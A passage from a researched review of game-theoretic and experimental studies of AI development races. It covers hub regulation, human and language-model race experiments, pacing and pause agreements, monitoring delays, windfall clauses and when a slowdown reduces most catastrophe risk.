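Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race with p_r = 0.5, making these hubs safe greatly reduced unsafe behaviour among other developers. At p_r = 0.1, where developers earn more by taking risks, it had a much weaker effect and so caused little excessive caution. In a long race, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone safe, even at p_r = 0.1. Regulating only the biggest companies is therefore quite effective in both short and long races, but it is more likely to cause excessive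 caution in a long one.

The hubs' influence depends on the assumption that players copy those with high total earnings, which hubs have because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided earnings by the number of rivals, the advantage of unequal networks nearly vanished. The results also offer little help if a few leading AI companies all compete with one another, because those companies would form an even network.

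### People in a laboratory race

In an experiment published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other person. In each round, players earned 1 each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. A safe choice moved a player 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps.

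The player who was ahead at the end won 100, or 50 after a tie. Only a winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk times the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds, though the researchers mistakenly told players it was ten. Spread over nine rounds, the prize was worth about 11 per round, nearly three times the market's income of 4. In the standard short race, the prize per round is 25 times the market's income.

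The experiment varied only the maximum risk. Players made unsafe choices 64 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. The planned comparison, between 60 and 90 per cent, showed no difference (an effect size of −0.03 standard deviations). The lowest-risk group made more unsafe choices than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the others. Once they adjusted for nationality and other traits, risk had no significant effect.

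The rival's behaviour mattered more. An unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose unsafely in the next round by about 2.3. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After players had chosen unsafely themselves, the relationship was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses and describe them as exploratory.

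The experiment did not vary the horizon, since all players faced the same stopping rule. After round five, their expected wait never got shorter, so the results can't show how people behave as a finish approaches.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models played the game. The study kept the same payoffs, risk levels and hidden stopping rule, so it did not vary the horizon either. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The human average was 56 per cent.

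An evolutionary model of the game predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at low, medium and high risk, respectively. Human players showed no comparable drop. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the prediction, choosing unsafe play in nearly every low-risk round and almost no high-risk rounds.

Being behind had no consistent effect on how often models made unsafe choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as keen on risk, it chose unsafely more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe choices put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafely about 85 per cent of the time in any position.

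Changing the prompt's description of the executive's attitude from the most cautious to the boldest also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is unclear how well the players understood the race, because Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled 97 per cent of the rules but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. These results are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

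### When nobody knows the deadline

*Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) reports an older experiment that did vary what players knew about timing. The researchers put 246 people, mostly students in Brussels, into groups of six. Each person started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund every round. If the group failed to collect 120 before the game ended, everyone had a 90 per cent chance of losing what they had left.

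Some groups knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Others knew that it had a one-in-three chance of ending each round from round eight, and others that it had a one-in-five chance from round six. The average length was ten rounds in every case.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that people paid earlier when the deadline was uncertain. Among groups that reached the target, those with a known deadline did so only in the last round, while those without one took eight rounds on average. About two thirds of groups succeeded when the deadline was certain, and a similar share did when the uncertainty was small. Fewer succeeded when the game could end after six rounds, because many hadn't yet paid enough. Uncertainty also made contributions less equal, and members of successful groups paid more after others had done so.

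This suggests that an uncertain date for transformative AI could lead people to take precautions earlier. However, all six players in the game wanted to reach the same target and, unlike in a race, nobody gained by getting there first. If an early end means that a rival has won, the same uncertainty could make players hurry.

The experiment also kept the expected length fixed at ten rounds, so none of the three studies tested whether people take more risks when they expect a shorter race. Researchers could easily test this with the race game. With the same prize of 100, cutting the chance of ending from 20 to 2 per cent would raise the expected length from 9 rounds to 54 and bring the prize below 2 per round, which is less than the market's income.

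### Followers who gamble and followers who give up

Economists who studied patent races in the 1980s expected followers to behave differently. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) showed that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), progress depends partly on luck, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee staying ahead, and should compete only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite.

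These results concern effort, which costs money. A firm that is far behind saves that money by giving up. In the laboratory race, players couldn't leave, and the unsafe choice was faster and paid more in every round. A player who was sure to lose risked nothing by choosing it, because only winners could suffer a setback. Followers may therefore have been unsafe because it paid more and carried no risk for them, rather than because they feared falling behind.

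The gaps between players were also small. A player who was always safe fell only 2.5 steps behind an always-unsafe rival in five rounds, and could recover if the rival became more cautious. Patent-race theory also predicts strong competition when races are close. Both findings could hold for AI. Developers just behind the leader might take risks to overtake it, while those far behind might leave the race or settle for a smaller market.

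The lag a company can make up depends on how much time is left in the race. A company that is six months behind a leader with one year to go must work 1.5 times as fast as the leader to catch up by the finish. With ten years to go, it needs to work only 5 per cent faster. The same lag could therefore push a company to skip its precautions or give up when the finish is near, but leave it time to catch up safely when the finish is far away. Penalties and pledges matter most for companies that are still close enough to the leader that skipping precautions might let them win.

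## Mutual restraint and the time left to answer a breach

No higher authority can collect fines from the United States and China. The two countries may still hold back if each expects the other to respond to a breach by racing. This threat deters only if enough of the race remains for the response to hurt the violator, so its strength depends on how far off transformative AI is expected to be.

### Why restraint needs a future

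Suppose two developers choose every month whether to race or hold back. Each earns 3 a month if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other loses 1. In any single month, each developer earns more by racing, whatever the other does.

If both sides know that the race ends after exactly 24 months, restraint breaks down. Neither can answer a breach that happens in month 24, so both will race then. That leaves neither with a reason to hold back in month 23, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

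Uncertainty about when the race will end can prevent this. Suppose the race continues after each month with probability δ, and each developer races permanently once it sees the other do so. A developer that breaches then gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later month of the race. Holding back is at least as good as breaching if δ is at least one half, meaning the developers expect the race to last at least two months.

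If a breach stays hidden for k months, the cheater collects the extra 2 for k months, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/2. For restraint to hold, the expected race must last at least about nine months if detection takes six months, and about eighteen if it takes a year. A developer that halves its estimate of the horizon therefore needs to discover breaches roughly twice as fast.

Uncertainty about when the end will come does not help if both developers can name a date after which it will be too close for restraint to be worthwhile. Both will race from that date on, so neither has a reason to hold back just before it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period. The example also has no prize for finishing first. With a large prize, a breach just before the end could win the race, as in the late sprint described earlier.

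This assumes racing is the better choice in the last round. If the risk of disaster is high enough, a developer may prefer to stop as long as its rival stops too.

### When firms can pace without a regulator

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow AI development without a government making them. In their model, two firms choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability A is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, which is the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g below 1.

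A disaster is impossible while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard of disaster that may grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm i earns e^(αA_i − βA_j), so its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. A firm that races moves at speed 1, while one that paces moves along the threshold at speed g.

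The table shows the outcomes the firms can settle on when they start tied at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. The example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

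The lower limit is the extra profit growth that the firms get when both race instead of pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, even two firms that trusted each other completely would race. The upper limit is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. A leader does this voluntarily only if the hazard is larger than that.

If time is measured in years, hazards of 0.5 and 1 mean a 39 and a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. These limits are so high because a year of racing in this example would multiply a firm's profit by 7.4 if its rival stood still. If a year of racing multiplied profit by only 1.5, with β still half of α, the limits would be about 10 and 18 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, but firms that also cared about harm to others would pace at lower hazards.

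Between the limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader at the threshold has a small lead. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader does best to wait for it. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 by waiting and then resuming the race, and 0.3448 by racing at once. Because the difference is only 1.5 per cent, a modest reward could persuade this leader to slow down first.

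Pacing can also come too late. If capability is far ahead of safety, the firms would have to pause for a long time, losing growth while the systems they have already built remain dangerous. Once the gap is large enough, they do better to keep racing, even if each would have chosen pacing earlier.

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models for a period L before deploying them. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and keeps that lead afterwards. Pacing fails for any L if the hazard is below the lower limit, and can last for any L if the hazard is at or above the upper limit. Between the limits, pacing holds only if L is short enough.

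For a hazard of 0.8 and r = 3, with the other values as before, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. A breach is worth 0.36 if the rival sees it at once and 0.43 if the rival never sees it. Pacing is therefore the better choice only if the rival would detect a breach within 0.35 years, or about four months. That limit is one month at a hazard of 0.6 and about ten months at 0.95. Outside evaluators who can inspect unreleased models would shorten the delay in detection, which is why Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to let them in.

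### Slow news and low trust

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably back a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) quotes both men and examines why firms that want to stop together might still find it hard.

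Here both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and they can't restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, backward induction now leads to restraint. At some level of risk, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too than increase its lead. The rival can therefore stop first, knowing that the other firm will see this and do the same.

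That chain breaks if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to disaster until the other finds out. Fudenberg and Koh let the news arrive after a random delay and found that endless racing becomes self-sustaining if the average delay exceeds (λ − α + β)/(rα), where λ is the hazard. If the firms do race endlessly, disaster is certain to come eventually. Stopping together remains possible, but neither firm can bring it about alone.

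In their main example, with λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 years if time is measured in years. Disaster would arrive after one year on average, so monitoring would have to be extremely slow to cause endless racing by itself. If the delay is shorter than the limit, both firms eventually stop, but each tries to stop second, and they overshoot the safer stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

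Distrust does more damage. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a type that never stops, neither will stop, and racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. At moderate trust, sensible firms may either stop together or race forever. At high trust, endless racing between two sensible firms becomes less likely, and its maximum probability falls with the square of the odds that a rival is sensible. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a low-trust position in September 2026, as the Center for American Progress reported: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

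When firms trust each other moderately, better monitoring can make them less likely to stop racing. Two firms can stop together on an agreed date without waiting for proof that the other has stopped, or one can stop first and the other follow when it finds out. The sooner a firm would learn that the other has stopped, the less it loses by racing past the agreed date and waiting for proof. If both firms wait, neither stops and no proof ever comes. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when firms would find out even sooner.

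In the same example, suppose each firm sees an 8 per cent chance that the other is sensible. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, and they can stop one after the other if it takes less than about seven months. Between those two delays, they race until disaster. Such low trust is enough for them to stop only because this race is so deadly. Even so, a government planning inspections might do better to introduce fast monitoring all at once than to improve slow monitoring gradually.

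Fudenberg and Koh also warn that a uniformly higher risk can prolong the race when the danger remains after development stops, because firms that already face a high permanent risk have less future profit to protect. This reverses their main result, in which a more dangerous technology makes firms stop sooner.

### What a nearer finish would change in these models

In both models, no firm ever wins the race, and each earns profits for as long as it survives. A belief about when transformative AI will arrive can therefore affect the models only through their parameters, and it could change several of them in opposite directions.

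Suppose both firms come to believe that the race will end in about a year on average, after which neither can earn anything more. This adds 1 to the discount rate r. The tolerable delay then falls from four months to three in the example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and from 15 years to about 16 months in the example from *Racing to Ruin*.

A real finish would also reward whoever was ahead, much as a rise in α does, and a rise in α does much more harm to pacing. In the first example, raising α from 2 to 2.4 cuts the tolerable delay from four months to about one, and above 2.6 the firms cannot sustain pacing. However, a firm that expects the finish soon may also expect more dangerous systems, and a higher hazard makes pacing easier.

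Firms' beliefs affect the discount rate and the value of a lead, but not the speed of safety research or the true hazard. Firms do, however, respond to the hazard they perceive. A regulator that convinces them that powerful AI is close might therefore encourage either restraint or racing, depending on whether they respond more to the danger or to the prize.

### A pause that becomes harder to keep

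In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, studied how long a pause between two countries could last. Gan starts with a follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at constant speed, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

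As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. If copying supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress at first, a leader with a six-month lead has about twelve months before the follower catches up. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, also starts from twelve months.

Suppose both countries pause but keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months, which in this model doubles research capacity every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but the later the follower breaks the agreement, the faster it can close the gap. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it broke the agreement after one year, and 5.74 months after two. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme.

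Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breach. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, but only 1 if it does, because both are then racing again. With a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery, cheating is no better than complying.

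If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, they discover it within a response window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this probability to be at least about 32%, so m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

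| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The time left to answer a breach shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth, so each country's payoff from cooperating would fall below the 1 it gets from racing.

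Gan found several ways to move that date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
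| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and the figure for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, is the point after which a country that broke the pause could not overtake the leader before both restart. Unlike the other figures, it does not mark the month when cooperation collapses.

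A fixed end date undermines restraint when a last-minute breach brings an immediate gain, as in the earlier reasoning about a known last round, but a secret programme takes months to succeed. In the baseline example, a breach becomes too tempting to deter at month 18.9 and then needs another 6.89 months, so a pause of up to about 26 months would end before such a breach could overtake the leader. This calculation is not Gan's, and it ignores whatever a cheat gains by narrowing the gap without overtaking the leader.

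### How much rests on assumptions

Gan chose illustrative numbers for the value of control, the chances of catastrophe in the game and the cost of monitoring. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The leader's own window for breaking the agreement is also fixed, at 12 months. If that window shrinks as chips accumulate, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

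The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. The breach matters only if a country can use a temporary lead, for example to coerce its rival.

With the least monitoring that deters a rational government, a breach would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

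When Gan replaced the assumed risks with those from the takeoff simulation, where racing leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the agreement could not work at first. A government that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart was not credible. The threat became credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation could then hold until month 10.4. With a much lower risk, cooperation could hold for only the first few days, because there was less to gain from pausing. The shrinking window for cooperation is a plausible mechanism, but the exact months are not forecasts.

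### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes Plan A, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

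Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power and let the other's inspectors into its data centres. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and gives one to two years as the expected time to prepare suitable monitoring technology. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the plan's writers, report that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

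A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's baseline allows. Under the same equations, the catch-up time would be about 1.2 months near the end of the fifth year. Monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of the assumed amount, and the other side would need to restart almost immediately. The comparison is loose because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which comes before AI reaches the level of top experts.

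Cheap monitoring might be realistic. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. This estimate is hard to compare with Gan's figure of 27, which is in units of national welfare. It also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect sensitive sites.

Plan A would let computing power keep growing, even though this growth shortens the response window. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, argues that more computing power is useful while countries cooperate, provided that they prepare ways to disable it if the deal fails. It also considers an open breakdown of the deal a bigger danger than a secret project. Gan's model covers only secret breaches, so even excellent inspection would leave the danger of an open breakdown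 in place.

Other proposals have no fixed restart date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit training and dangerous research until development could continue without catastrophic risk. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* objects that a permanent pause would eventually collapse and that secret projects become more likely to succeed the longer it lasts. Unlike a pause with a scheduled restart, an open-ended pause also puts no limit on how long a cheat has to catch up.

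### Signing early and pausing later

Gan's agreement game does not include the date of transformative AI, because it measures time from the start of the pause. The length of the takeoff period hardly matters either. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months moves the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The results depend instead on how much computing power accumulates during the pause, how much monitoring costs and how quickly a country can respond.

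This favours signing an agreement early but starting the pause later. Each month needed to restart development shortens cooperation by about four months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it by at least a year. Countries can work on reducing both restart time and monitoring costs before anyone stops development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can check compliance. If so, working inspections might also make states more willing to sign.

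Pausing long before the dangerous stage would use up some of the limited time in which firms can sustain cooperation. If they wait too long, however, safety may fall so far behind that they no longer gain by stopping. How much risk a pause removes at each stage is a separate question.

If transformative AI is expected within two years, there is little time to prepare monitoring, which takes one or two years. A short pause with a firm restart date is then easier to sustain than a five-year one. If it is expected in twenty years, countries could test inspections first, but they would also have longer to become equals in computing power. In Gan's model, that equality makes a pause harder, because neither side has a long lead to protect it while it responds to a breach.

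### Sharing the winnings before anyone knows the winner

Developers can also agree in advance to make winning less valuable, which reduces the temptation to break other agreements. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposes that firms promise to donate a significant share of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. As long as such profits seem unlikely, the promise costs little in expected income. A firm that thinks it will win next year would be giving away money it considers almost certain, so support might fade as transformative AI gets closer.

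Bova and colleagues added such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. They compared an early version, which firms sign before anyone's capability is known, with a late version, which firms sign once they know everyone's capability. The clause takes effect only if all firms sign. Each firm rates donations from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

In the standard example, with two firms and moderate enmity, firms accept an early clause that donates all the winnings if they rate donations at about 0.4 or lower. They accept a late clause that ensures complete safety if they rate donations at or below 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without the clause. This limit is always at least 0.5. Late clauses are often easier to agree on because firms can set the donated share just high enough to make the leader safe. With many competitors or strong enmity,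 early clauses can be easier to agree on, though firms then have good reason to accept either kind.

How much a leader gains by pledging to donate some of its winnings depends on the size of its lead. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and firms rate donations at 0.3. A leader that is 0.1 ahead has a safety level of only 0.2. Pledging 85 per cent of its winnings would make it completely safe and raise its expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.74. With a lead of 0.4, it needs to pledge only 26 per cent, and its payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.92. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it is already safe, so any pledge would lower its payoff and it will refuse.

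A late clause therefore keeps its appeal as long as the race stays close and no firm pulls safely ahead. How soon the race will end makes no difference by itself, because "late" refers only to what firms know. Time matters more for enforcement. Bova and colleagues warn that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, and that getting every competitor to sign could take a while, so they recommend preparing a clause early, even though a later one might be easier to negotiate.

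A pledge to give up a flat share of all profits would change nothing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because it would reduce the rewards of racing and pacing by the same proportion. A share that rises with profits would make a lead less valuable, which lowers α, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could then agree to pace at lower levels of danger.

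## When in the race a slowdown reduces most risk

A month of delay gives safety researchers another month to work, but it also means another month of living with existing AI systems that may be dangerous. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those systems are, how much danger lies ahead and how much researchers can learn in a month. All of these change during the race, so the same pause can lower the risk of catastrophe at one point and raise it at another.

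### What a month buys

Li Gan, whose work on agreements between countries appeared above, uses the same model of the takeoff period in several papers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures capability F from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses top human experts. The hazard at any moment is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

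Here h(F) is the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. k(F) is the danger of each further gain in capability, and v is the speed of those gains, so the hazard from these gains disappears during a pause. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time S rises by 0.69.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a worked example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which strict regulation could reduce to about 40 per cent. Gan adds that AI companies ("labs") spend half their computing power on capability research and 5 per cent on safety, and that computing power doubles every six months. Progress accelerates so much that AI passes through the second half of the capability range in the last three months, which carry three quarters of the risk.

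In this model, a month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8 per cent of all later hazard. Gan got that figure by assuming that a 12-month pause would achieve the AI Futures Project's reduction from 75 to 40 per cent. Because the model assumes that pauses work, it can only show when they would work best if safety research is about that productive.

Suppose a lab pauses and then continues exactly as it would have done. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the value of a month of pausing as:

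m × A − w

The value of a one-month pause is mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start of takeoff, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. With m = 0.086 and w = 0.002, the value of the pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent.

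The value of pausing falls as takeoff proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the existing model is dangerous to keep running, and too little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7 if the lab moves its idle research computing power to safety, but only until month 14.8 if it uses all its computing power to serve customers.

### Why competing labs turn the month down

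Gan's racing paper models how much delay three competing labs would accept. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Here, the value of a month is the reduction in total hazard when the labs slow this research enough to finish a month later. That value is 0.083 when they devote half their computing power to the research, and it shrinks as they slow down.

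A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would keep slowing them until another month was worth only 0.0025, the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A lab acting alone stops much sooner, when the value of a month reaches:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

With N = 3 labs and a monthly discount rate r of 0.0025, the first term is 0.0075. This is three times what it would be under a common rule, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds. The second term, 0.075, comes from competition for a prize worth half of the labs' total potential gain (π = 0.5). Each month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ = 0.075, so a one-year lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 per cent.

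| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and 75 per cent are inputs, since Gan chose κ so that racing labs would behave as in the AI Futures Project's example. The 69 months are a result that depends on computing power continuing to double every six months. After 69 months, the labs would have about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start, so even 0.06 per cent of it would be more than they started with. It is hard to see who would pay for so many chips while research was nearly at a standstill.

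Much of the labs' speed comes from competition for the prize. When racing carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, that risk would fall to 12 per cent if speed did not affect who won. It would fall only to 33 per cent if labs still competed but each took into account all the hazard from its own research. When racing carries a 25 per cent risk, counting the full hazard reduces risk more than removing the competition does, because it slows labs more.

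These results support the windfall pledges described earlier. Halving the prize's share of the labs' total gains, with κ unchanged, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately, because no lab could get ahead. But foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could read those findings too.

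### Shorter takeoff periods

Gan also varied the length of a full-speed takeoff while keeping κ and the 75 per cent risk at full speed the same:

| Full-speed takeoff | Research share when labs race | Time labs take when they race | Chance of catastrophe when they race | Time under a common rule | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7.0 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
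| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% | 65 months | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

Labs race harder in a short takeoff because a month of delay is worth less to them. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so an extra month with existing systems is more dangerous. At a research share of 50 per cent, this exposure reduces the value of a month's delay by 0.064 in a nine-month takeoff and by 0.026 in an 18-month one. Additional safety knowledge adds about 0.11 in both. The net value of a month in the shorter takeoff is about 0.046, well below the 0.083 that a racing lab requires.

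This result depends on the assumption that a full-speed takeoff is equally dangerous whatever its length. The comparison would change if a shorter takeoff were less dangerous because people spent less time exposed to risky systems.

Gan's model starts at takeoff, so the figures in the table are the same whether takeoff happens in 2027 or 2045. A distant horizon could still help by giving researchers more time beforehand. If they entered an 18-month takeoff with an extra year's worth of safety knowledge, and labs then developed AI at full speed, the chance of catastrophe in the model would be 39 per cent instead of 75, about the same as with the 12-month pause. This assumes that what researchers learn from weak systems also protects people from much stronger ones.

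### Racing at an expected loss

Labs in Gan's model slow down when the danger rises, because delay then prevents more harm. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, instead concludes that a bigger catastrophe does nothing to deter players who fear that a rival is about to win.

Two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence at a cost I. It is worth V and works safely with probability π. If it fails, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

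- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. A player prefers to deploy when πV > I, but expects to gain from deploying only when πV > I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region.

For example, suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. A player prefers to deploy once V exceeds 12.5, although deploying has a negative expected payoff until V reaches 62.5. At V = 30, the expected payoff is −26 from deploying and −40 from letting the rival deploy. If D doubles to 400, the player still prefers to deploy once V exceeds 12.5, but the expected payoff is now negative until V reaches 112.5. Tan concludes that even a serious accident, a "warning shot", would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

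The argument depends on the second payoff, which assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once and runs the same risk. If both could hold back and get nothing, neither would want to deploy at V = 30. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models have that option, which is why greater danger can help them stop. Tan's result fits a player who is sure that a rival will go ahead regardless. Such a player would refuse a month of delay however much risk it removed.

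Sharing the prize can close the region. In the example, giving the loser about 44 per cent of V is enough to close it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) suggests a different remedy, in which a regulator helps labs to cooperate and spends the fees on safety research. Kapelko concedes that funding this research could backfire if it also made AI more capable.

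Tan also expects the effect of inspections to change over the course of the race. As long as inspectors can show that nobody is close to deploying, players can take the time to be careful. Near the end, a player who learns that its rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system. A slowdown is therefore hardest to maintain in the last stage, which some people consider the best time for one.

### Pausing early or near the end

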